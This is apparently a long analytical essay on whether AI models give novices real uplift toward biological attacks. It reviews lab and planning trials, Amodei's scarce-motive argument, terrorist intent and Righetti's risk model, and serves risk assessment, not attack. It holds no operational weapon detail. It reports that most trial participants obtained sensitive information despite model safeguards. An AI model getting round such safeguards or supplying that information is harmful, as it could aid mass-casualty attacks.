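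The models, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4, came from the same generation as those at Active Site. Within about a year, one study found a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks and the other found no clear gain in lab work. Together, these results are the best evidence available that test scores overstate practical help. The comparison is imperfect because the people and the problems differed. In the computer-based study, ten of the 57 participants did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks between them, while the other 47 typically did one long task each.

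Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could provide. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which weakens the idea that refusals alone have kept people safe.

Planning an attack lies somewhere between answering questions and doing laboratory work. An early RAND study, using models from the summer of 2023, had 15 teams plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between those with a model and those without. A far larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), had 527 participants with a little relevant education write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks.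 In the biological scenario, they played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted at least 100 casualties. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from the start and when they used it to revise an existing one. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the limits.

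Specialists rated the model's teaching as equal to or better than an expert's in 19% of the biological cases, well above the 10% that Gupta and colleagues had set as the threshold for concern. Yet plans made with the model were not materially better than those that people wrote with a search engine. A company that had measured only the quality of instruction would have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

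| Study | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the central tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with slight training | Written attack plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

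Nobody carried out the Amazon plans, so the grades are specialists' guesses about what would have happened. The requirement that both kinds of planning improve is also strict, so a smaller but real benefit could fail to meet it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that AI help with planning probably raises both the number of attempted terrorist attacks and the share that succeed, but they expect physical obstacles to limit how bad the attacks would be.

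Anthropic's trials suggest more uplift. Zhang and colleagues report that novices in its tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 got notable help with planning to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the stricter protections for Opus 4. But they add that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with samples of eight to ten people. These trials also measured planning rather than laboratory work.

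### Clumsy hands or bad advice

AI helped little at Active Site, and whether better models would change that depends on why the participants failed. Better models won't change much if they failed because they lacked hands-on training, but might change a lot if they failed because the models gave them wrong information.

Hong and colleagues found signs of both. Participants in each group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if people learn sterile technique best by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. But heavier users did no better than light ones in cell culture, and the models often got the DNA task wrong.

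*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines that DNA task using the transcripts and notebooks. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17, a pure reasoning problem that a model ought to solve. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if most had failed during the lab work.

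Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose an unsuitable method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench among those 29 was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

The correction is substantial, although 41% is probably too high. People who chose the right pieces may well have been more careful, and the rest might have failed at the bench even with the right pieces. The correction also applies to just one of the five tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

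In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean too many different things. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably in weeks or months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a new kind of failure. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some teenagers do genetic experiments at home.

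Their case depends on the premise, which sceptics would dispute, that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The Active Site results partly support this premise. The planners had thought cell culture would be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it alone. DNA assembly and virus production, however, proved much harder than expected.

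### Newer models and better-trained users

All the laboratory evidence comes from models that are now more than a year old. The newest models available in Active Site's trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived while it was under way, and several generations have followed. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues described laboratory trials with more advanced models as still to come.

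The indirect evidence is that models have improved at the things that went wrong. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, August 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to bear on real risk. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* tests whether models can work out the changes that scientists had to make before a published protocol would work in their own laboratory. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, GPT-5.6 scored 47.1%, and Kimi K3, an open model, scored 45.7%. Benchling is a vendor using its own benchmark, and even the best model left about four in ten problems unsolved.

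Models can contribute to physical experiments when skilled people work with them. In a project that OpenAI ran with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 proposed changes to a common DNA-copying procedure over several rounds of experiments, and the changes made it 79 times as efficient. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra includes an outside test of how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own, but that the test was run in simulation.

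The companies wrote the thresholds for people with a basic technical background, not for complete beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Half the participants in the Active Site study were studying biology or a closely related subject, but hardly any had worked in a laboratory. A null result for them is weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained technician, and even weaker evidence of how much it would help a postdoc.

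The claim that models give no useful help is therefore well supported for beginners using mid-2025 models, but applying it to trained people or to late-2026 models is mostly extrapolation.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

Anthropic and OpenAI added their first protections in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous. Neither company claimed to have shown that its models were dangerous, which would have required much more evidence.

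Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, points out in a post for METR (2026) that companies could once use biology tests to help rule out risk, because the models did worse than experts. A model that can't answer an expert's questions is unlikely to help a novice much. Companies lost that evidence of safety when o3 outscored the virologists. But a high score leaves the risk uncertain, since a model can know all the answers and still fail to get a novice through the work.

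A developer that waited for better evidence before acting would wait a long time. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Filters also take months to build, and Righetti argues that they should be ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

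Suppose a company adds protections whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model would give an attacker serious help. If ten models in a row sit exactly at 10%, and the risks are independent, then on average nine of the ten would be harmless, and there is a 35% chance that all of them would be. Even if all ten were harmless, the threshold would have worked as designed.

So the absence of attacks after May 2025 doesn't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI made a mistake, since it is consistent with a threshold set low on purpose. But a lack of harm, however long it lasts, can't show that such a threshold is wrong, so the threshold needs some other check, and trials are the obvious one. Righetti would run them about twice a year and use them to correct the quicker tests, at least where a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. That doesn't work for open-weight models, which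 nobody can recall once they are released.

The defence from caution has also weakened as the companies have made stronger claims. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic was citing what the model had demonstrated, though it still conceded, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which capabilities matter. Righetti has suggested that it would help to have a result such as a laboratory trial in which AI raises novices' success rate by something like 15 percentage points. The forecasters don't expect one soon. After they saw the 2025 results, their median guess was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models.

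## The view that scarce motive is weak protection

Dario Amodei agrees that very few people want to kill on a vast scale, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on that scarcity for protection. In his January 2026 essay, he argues that a lack of skill has held back most of those who do, and that AI may soon supply that skill. If he is right, the absence of AI-enabled mass harm since May 2025 is poor evidence about the coming years.

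### Motive without ability

The argument starts from the claim that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. As long as only a few highly trained people can release one, individuals and small groups pose a limited danger.

Amodei then suggests that people with more ability may tend to have less motive, because trained biologists usually have careers to lose. The exceptions became famous because they were so unusual. He names the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, along with the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks they weren't able to. That is plausible for Aum but doubtful for Ivins, who may never have wanted an epidemic. According to the Combating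 Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* (2022), the anthrax letters were meant at least partly to exploit people's fear of disease.

Amodei worries less about a model that recites facts than about one that helps an average person through each problem over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone who doesn't understand computers. Such a model would give a loner who wants to kill the abilities of a virologist, breaking the negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei fears that there may be many malicious people of average ability, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would sooner or later use it.

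The number of university graduates among terrorists seems to count against a negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei answers that the people who succeed at a hard attack will be able people, even if able people in general are less likely to want one. Suppose that people without training were five times as likely to want an attack, but trained people were a hundred times as likely to succeed. Trained people would then commit 20 times as many successful attacks per person. This accounts well for educated masterminds, but less well for the many engineers that Gambetta and Hertog found among terrorists generally, since joining a terrorist group doesn't require a degree.

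In the report for GovAI, Luca Righetti assumes instead that people with more training in biology are more likely to attempt an attack. Righetti gives people with doctorates in laboratory biology an attempt rate ten times that of science graduates and thirty times that of everybody else. A virologist is more likely to consider causing an epidemic, and people are more likely to try what they expect to manage. The experts and forecasters Righetti surveyed also thought biologists were much more likely to try.

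These positions can be reconciled, because Amodei is discussing the wish to kill and Righetti is estimating attempts. A biologist may be less likely than other people to want mass deaths, but far more likely to act on that wish if they have it. Righetti's version is no more comforting. If people attempt what they think they can do, untrained people make few attempts partly because they lack training, and a good enough tutor would lead more of them to try.

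For now, the weakest premise is that a model can help a beginner this much. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The Active Site laboratory trial tested models of the same generation and found a smaller benefit on a typical task, with a margin of error that includes a doubling but not a tripling. However, Amodei's main criticism of sceptics is that they judge current models and ignore how fast the technology improves.

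### Joy, Karnofsky and Bostrom

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made this argument in 2000 in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that Amodei quotes at length. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to let small groups cause comparable destruction without large facilities. He foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei finds Joy too pessimistic and rejects his proposal that humanity give up whole areas of technology, but calls his concerns prescient.

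Twenty-six years later, no individual has used any of the three technologies to kill on the scale Joy feared. A sceptic can fairly count this against his prediction, but a defender can reply that genetics still demands a great deal of expertise, so the prediction's condition does not yet hold.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who now writes about AI risk, describes two populations that barely overlap: people who could make a weapon of mass killing and people who would want to use one. The argument holds even if ability and willingness are unrelated. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is able and one in a million is willing. Among eight billion people, 800,000 are able and 8,000 are willing, but the expected number who are both is less than one. If AI made one person in 100 able, that number would rise to 80, even if no more people were willing.

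Karnofsky responded to the danger by proposing "if-then" commitments, which depend on a model's capabilities alone. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes them as commitments developers would make so that a model could be shut down once it showed dangerous capabilities and before anyone had misused it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that human motives vary so widely that a large population will contain some actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He calls these actors the "apocalyptic residual". He imagines a world in which physics happened to make nuclear weapons easy to build from ordinary materials, and argues that civilisation there would not have lasted long, even if nearly everyone was peaceful.

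The thought experiment assumes a weapon that is easy to make and certain to work, so it is less persuasive for weapons that are harder to make or less reliable. There is no sign in the laboratory trials so far that AI has made biology nearly that easy. The remedies are also uncomfortable. Bostrom discusses very extensive surveillance as one of them, and Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

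Joy, Karnofsky and Bostrom would all see taking comfort from the record as an example of what Carpenter and colleagues call the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. The record of biological attacks comes from a time when very few people could carry one out, so we can't infer from it how a million newly able people would behave. But anyone can imagine a disaster that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses, partly to stop implausible stories from carrying too much weight.

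### A tiny rate and many people

Righetti, writing for GovAI, estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could now engineer a virus and overcome the practical obstacles, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000. The estimate would rise to about 981,000 if AI enabled another tenth of all science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped attackers with planning.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten million of the people already able makes an attempt each year. The total number of attempts then depends on how willing the 892,000 newly able people are by comparison.

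| Willingness of the newly able | Attempts per year | Average gap between attempts | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomers (today) | 0.009 | 112 years | 9% |
| One tenth as willing | 0.018 | 56 years | 16% |
| Equally willing | 0.098 | 10 years | 63% |
| Ten times as willing | 0.90 | 13 months | more than 99% |

If people who gain the ability are as willing to attack as those who already had it, an attempt is more likely than not within a decade, even though only one in ten million able people makes one in a given year. If they are a tenth as willing, an elevenfold increase in the number of able people only doubles the number of attempts. Who gains the ability therefore matters at least as much as how many people do.

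Amodei's reasoning supports the lower rows of the table, since he thinks people who lack the ability to attack are more willing to do so than those who have it. GovAI's results lie between the second and third rows. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%. A released virus may fail to spread, and Righetti puts its chance of causing an epidemic at about one in five. At that rate, one attempt every ten years would lead to an epidemic about every fifty years.

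The scenario also assumes that AI raises graduates' success in the laboratory by ten percentage points, which is far from anything observed. At Active Site, the group with AI did slightly worse on the central tasks than the group without it.

### The objection Amodei takes most seriously

Amodei thinks the best objection is that bad actors may not do what the models make possible, and he says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. He cites the impatience of disturbed loners and the drawbacks of the weapons, and he also mentions that murderers follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though no new technology explains the change.

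The record of people who attacked out of private grudges or delusions offers some evidence for this. They account for about 17% of the biological incidents in the database used in the Combating Terrorism Center's study. In earlier research on chemical and biological attackers, this group was the most likely to target individuals and to contaminate food or other products. Most of these attackers want to poison particular people and would have little use for instruction in virology.

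Amodei nevertheless calls the lack of inclination "very flimsy protection". He points out that the motives of disturbed loners can change for any reason or none, which is true but gives no reason to expect them to change for the worse. He is more persuasive when he notes that ideological terrorists will spend the time required, because the objection applied only to loners. He also expects that someone will eventually want to kill as many people as possible, and says that this only has to happen once.

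One such person would be enough only if they also succeeded, and most people who try something this difficult fail. Amodei's argument here depends on the size of the possible harm, which keeps the expected loss large even if attempts are rare and usually fail.

Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible. He thinks the danger comes from the risk adding up across millions of people over a few years. Eighteen months without an attack is therefore consistent with his view but doesn't support it.

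Amodei's conclusion is more modest than his argument might suggest. He uses the argument to justify filters on biological questions, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A company can bear that cost to guard against a risk it considers unlikely. He also wants laws that begin with transparency, but he thinks stopping AI development altogether is untenable.

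### Publicity and the choice of weapon

A simple calculation holds willingness fixed, which may overstate or understate how much scarce motive protects us. If people become more willing when a method gets easier or more famous, scarcity will protect less as AI improves. The best-known evidence that willingness can grow this way comes from al-Qaeda.

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, sent the group's military chief a message about chemical and biological weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, from files on a computer that a Wall Street Journal reporter bought in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". By his account, the enemy had repeatedly said that people could make such weapons simply, with easily available materials.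 The programme began the following month.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same quantity of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead said that Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway had aroused al-Qaeda's interest. On either account, something outside the group drew its attention to these weapons.

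The message is weaker evidence than it appears, because the wish to kill came before the publicity. Osama bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. The publicity seems to have directed an existing ambition towards a particular weapon. The initial commitment was also shallow, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, less than a hobbyist might spend.

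Even so, the episode is awkward for anyone who warns about AI and biology. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Rethinking Bio-Chemical Dangers* lists, among the risks of overestimating the threat, that publicity may embolden criminals and terrorists to attempt what the public fears. AI developers, including Amodei in his essay, now publish both of the messages that Zawahiri took from his enemies: that the weapons could kill enormous numbers of people and that they are getting easier to make.

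Vehicle attacks show imitation more clearly. Cars and crowds had existed for a century, and al-Qaeda's English-language magazine recommended the method in 2010 without much effect. In September 2014 the Islamic State's spokesman urged sympathisers in the West to kill with whatever they had, including cars. A lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016, and drivers attacked crowds in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona within about a year. Bergen's account in CTC Sentinel also includes an Islamic State sympathiser who killed eight people in Manhattan in 2017 and a right-wing extremist who killed a woman that year by driving into protesters in Charlottesville, so the method was not confined to one ideology.

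Driving had not become any easier in those years. A prominent appeal and a few successes were apparently enough to make attackers switch to vehicles, which shows how quickly a choice of weapon can change. But anyone with a driving licence can carry out a vehicle attack, so the switch is not evidence that biological attacks would spread in the same way, unless AI made them nearly as simple.

Attackers' numbers can change as well as their methods. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, according to figures GovAI cites, and about half involved people inspired by a group but not connected to it. Righetti also mentions studies suggesting that media coverage leads to further suicides and public shootings. In the calculation above, tripling the rate of attempts would matter a great deal, though less than multiplying the number of able people by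 eleven.

Potential copycats currently have no successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent to imitate. The lack of an example offers some protection, but one widely reported success might quickly remove it. The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that the copycat effect has limits. They received enormous publicity and prompted many hoaxes, which were easy to carry out, but no comparable series of deadly letters followed.

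### What COVID-19 did not change

COVID-19 killed millions and disrupted nearly every country, which publicised the potential harm of biological weapons far more than Cohen's demonstration with a bag of sugar. If such publicity were enough to create intent, terrorist groups should have started new biological weapons programmes in response.

RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons*, a 2022 study of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, concludes that neither group is likely to pursue biological weapons. GovAI's report cites the study as a sign that the pandemic did not make these weapons more prominent in either group's thinking. This is the best evidence that intent can remain unchanged even after a pandemic shows how much harm a disease can do.

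However, RAND judged pursuit unlikely because of the difficulties involved and the easier alternatives, and AI could reduce those difficulties. A group that avoids a weapon because it is hard to make might pursue it if it became easier.

The pandemic also tested only half of what Zawahiri had noticed. It showed everybody that a virus can do terrible damage, but gave nobody a reason to think that making one was simple. *Why COVID probably hasn't helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022), a shorter version of *Going Viral* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes COVID-19's contribution to terrorists' technical abilities as "likely modest at best". The pandemic therefore offers evidence about the effect of publicizing the harm, but hardly any about what happens when the means become easier to obtain.

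It may also have affected different groups in opposite ways. The Combating Terrorism Center's researchers expect interest to have grown among groups with boundless aims, such as apocalyptic cults and some environmental, far-right and Islamist extremists, and to have fallen among groups with supporters to protect. They inferred this from the groups' ideologies and had no count of groups that changed their minds. Some Islamic State supporters and right-wing extremists did talk of exploiting the virus, which is far less than setting up a programme to do it.

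RAND's conclusion covers only two jihadist organisations, so it doesn't show how the pandemic affected apocalyptic cults or violent environmentalists. Even on jihadists the two studies differ in emphasis, although a group can become more interested in a weapon and still be unlikely to pursue it. Groups that might want a pandemic are rare and usually incompetent, but they are the ones Bostrom has in mind. The *Bulletin* article recommends that police and intelligence agencies prioritise them because such groups may have few alternatives to biological weapons.

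### The pull of simple methods

Terrorists' preference for familiar weapons is a better argument for the sceptics than COVID-19. War on the Rocks noted in 2020 that groups of nearly every ideology have considered biological weapons. Most of them kept using guns and bombs. The idea has therefore been available for decades, but few people have acted on it.

Several scholars whom Bergen cites in CTC Sentinel think that terrorists choose technology that is accessible and reliable. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian add that terrorists are seldom technological pioneers but are often "capable adopters". This makes a first AI-assisted biological attack less likely, because it would require a pioneer. If that attack succeeded, the same tendency would protect much less against a second, because other terrorists could adopt a proven method.

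Ambition can also lead attackers to abandon their usual simple methods. Al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of the plan to use several aircraft as weapons because of its scale and complexity, according to the official American inquiry into 11 September, which GovAI's report cites. They did prefer simple methods, but they went ahead once someone persuaded them that this complicated one would work.

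These cases suggest that the wish to kill is more stable than the choice of weapon. Neither Cohen's bag of sugar nor the pandemic seems to have turned peaceful people into murderers. But killers readily switch methods when a new one looks feasible, and AI might make more methods feasible. This effect is limited because, as Olvera points out, AI makes the alternatives easier too. A biological weapon would have to become more attractive than a gun, not just easier than it used to be.

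Righetti's GovAI report is unusual in putting a number on this response. Righetti reasons that someone who faces a year of work for a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who faces three months for a 20% chance. The scenario with AI coaching therefore doubles the attempt rate for everyone without a biology doctorate. On the report's central figures, growth in the number of able people would alone multiply attempts by a little under five, and the higher attempt rate raises that to about eight. The factor of two is a guess about an effect that nobody has measured, and the true figure might be close to one.

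### Impatience and poor planning

Sceptics also reply that an AI model can't change its user's character, so someone who gives up easily, boasts to friends and forgets the essentials will still do so with the best model.

GovAI's figures support this. Of would-be attackers prepared to spend at least a month on a biological weapon, Righetti estimates that 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The estimates draw on past bomb plots and expert surveys, with a rough check against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. The surveyed experts and forecasters expected fewer attackers to persist, with about 5% lasting a year.

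Those forecasters put a science graduate's chance of making a virus at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Righetti calculates that 85% of the overall chance came from the minority who would carry on for at least six months. To make most would-be attackers more capable, an AI tutor would have to help people who quit early as well as this minority.

The sceptics' answer could fail if AI shortens the work, even if it makes no one more patient. On Righetti's estimates, cutting a project from a year to three months would quadruple the share of people who lasted to the end, from 8% to 32%. On the forecasters' estimates, it would multiply the share by seven. The time savings measured so far are small. The novices at Active Site finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner with AI, which would not be enough to help many people who would otherwise quit after a month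 to finish.

Bad planning may be harder for AI to fix. Between about a fifth and three quarters of lone attackers reveal something of their intentions beforehand, depending on the study and what it counts. A model that drafts a plan can't stop its user from telling a friend about it. However, another study that GovAI cites found that lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 for members of groups. Careless attackers aren't always caught quickly, though some of those in the study may have done very little in the meantime.

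AI may also create fewer competent attackers than the number of newly able people suggests. Righetti assumes that anyone who has managed the laboratory work alone is probably careful and determined, and therefore has a better chance of handling secrecy and supplies. If a model carried people through the laboratory stage, that stage would no longer weed out the careless. More people would then have to handle secrecy and supplies, and a larger share of them would fail.

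This answer holds as long as the user does the organising. It would be weaker against the "powerful AI" Amodei has in mind, which could order materials, direct experiments and work for weeks without close supervision. The AI would then do the planning, and the attacker would need less patience.

The answer fits groups worst. Al-Qaeda's leaders had patience and intent, but expertise was one of the things they could not find. Zawahiri wrote that finding a specialist would be the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to a weapon. The group dismissed its first scientist in 2000 after poor results, and its second had only a bachelor's degree. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's history, the programme was characterised by its failure to recruit scientists with access to what it needed.

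## How many people seek mass casualties: the counts and the estimates

Researchers have counted the plots and attacks that became public, and Luca Righetti of GovAI has combined those counts with other evidence to estimate how many people might try to start an epidemic. Both approaches suggest that very few people try, but the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

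### The historical counts

START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the fullest public database of people and groups outside governments who have tried to get or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The database leaves out most purely criminal cases and counts plots, possession of an agent and attacks as events. War on the Rocks listed 88 American events between 1990 and 2013: 47 attacks, six cases of possession without an attack, and 35 plots or failed attempts to get an agent.

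GovAI's report counts 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon in START's database, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Individuals who pursued biological agents succeeded less often, in 10 of 48 cases. START's own summary, in Binder (2025), *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events from 1990 to mid-2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. The totals differ partly because START keeps adding cases, some of them decades old.

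That is about 17 events a year worldwide, and even this overstates how many people wanted mass deaths, because START classifies events by the material involved, whatever the attacker hoped to achieve. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) covers the same database up to 2020. It reports that 26 of the chemical events involved butyric acid, which is known more for its smell than its lethality, and four of the biological events involved sewage.

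In Binder's figures, only 65 of the 284 attacks (23%) caused any known deaths from the agent itself. The known deaths total 546, or about two per attack, but the true number is probably higher because public information is missing for 28 attacks. Tin and colleagues give a larger total of 980 deaths, probably because they include people who died from other causes in the same events, such as explosions. Chemical weapons account for 965 of those deaths and biological weapons for 19.

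Tin and colleagues put the average at 0.15 deaths per biological attack, but they divide the 19 deaths by all 123 biological events, including plots that never led to an attack. Binder counted 28 biological attacks or attempted attacks. Even if all 19 deaths came from those 28, the average would be less than one.

Other researchers have used different rules to count biological cases. *From pandemics to preparedness* covers terrorist attacks since 1970. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, uses a list that also includes hoaxes and threats. Seth Carus, whose work GovAI cites, looked for twentieth-century terrorists who had shown any interest in a biological weapon.

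| Source | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | 1990–2024 | 28 attacks or attempted attacks |
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | 123 events, including plots |
| *From pandemics to preparedness* | 1970–2019 | 33 attacks |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | 1972–2014 | 42 incidents, including hoaxes |
| Carus | 1900–1999 | 14 cases of interest, 8 of which led to a weapon |

The modern counts range from fewer than one biological case a year to about four, depending on the definition. All of them record very few deaths. An earlier study by Tin's group, which GovAI also cites, found nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters.

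*Breaking taboos* reports that only 433 of the 181,691 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2017, or 0.24%, involved CBRN weapons. According to GovAI, only 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11% of those in the United States killed anyone. These percentages don't measure the share of terrorists who wanted to kill, because some attackers wanted only to damage property or frighten people, while others planted bombs that failed.

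According to Binder, ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Every biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person. Cases often become public late, so the counts for recent years may be too low, but this delay can't explain a decline that began 25 years ago.

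The record is less clear about why there are so few cases. Binder concludes that the people involved generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological attempts are extremely uncommon and confined to criminal insiders. We would expect this if skilled people rarely want such weapons, but a database of attempts leaves out people who never tried because it was too difficult.

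### A few attacks cause much of the harm

An average of two deaths per attack can be misleading, because a small number of attacks can account for much of the death toll. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found that deaths per terrorist attack worldwide follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large attacks are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. They estimated that attacks at least ten times as deadly are roughly 25 times as rare.

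Suppose, for illustration, that every attack kills at least ten people and this pattern holds with no upper limit on deaths. Half of the attacks would kill 16 people or fewer, but the average would be 35. About one attack in 625 would kill 1,000 or more, and these attacks would account for about a sixth of all deaths. A record of 100 attacks would have an 85% chance of including no attack that large, so someone who relied on that record would probably underestimate the average.

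The problem is worse for epidemics. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills on average, and most fell between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the estimates dropped to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. More than half of the expected harm may therefore come from events larger than any in modern history.

No act of biological terrorism has come close to that scale. The historical counts are therefore useful for estimating how often people try, but almost useless for estimating how much damage a successful attack with a contagious agent would do. Righetti uses natural epidemics to estimate the damage.

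### Righetti's six factors

GovAI's report is the most detailed public attempt to estimate a yearly risk from counts like these. It covers only attacks in which individuals or groups of up to five people engineer a virus without direction from an organisation or a state. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The results therefore exclude large groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, state programmes and noncontagious agents such as anthrax.

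The model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with enough money to buy the equipment;
- the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
- the share of those who would also get past practical barriers such as secrecy and supplies;
- the attempt rate, counting only people who spend at least a month trying;
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic;
- the average number of deaths in that epidemic.

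The first four together give the number of attempts a year by people able to carry them out. Multiplying by the fifth gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth turns that into expected deaths. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and for everyone else.

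There is good data on the number of people. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti counts 16 years' worth of graduates as having current skills, assumes that 60% could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. He estimates the science graduates at 20 million and everyone else at 200 million.

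Righetti uses the historical success rates in the Maryland database and Carus's study as a rough guide to the third factor, how often an attacker gets past practical barriers. He then raises those rates for people who have already managed the laboratory work.

There is much less evidence about the chance of an epidemic. Righetti assumes a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He sets the average death toll at 2.5 million.

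### Four kinds of evidence for the attempt rate

The attempt rate is the factor most relevant to whether attackers are scarce. Righetti expects it to be harder for researchers to narrow down than the other factors, although governments may hold private information that would help. He draws on past CBRN cases, other kinds of violence, extreme beliefs and a survey.

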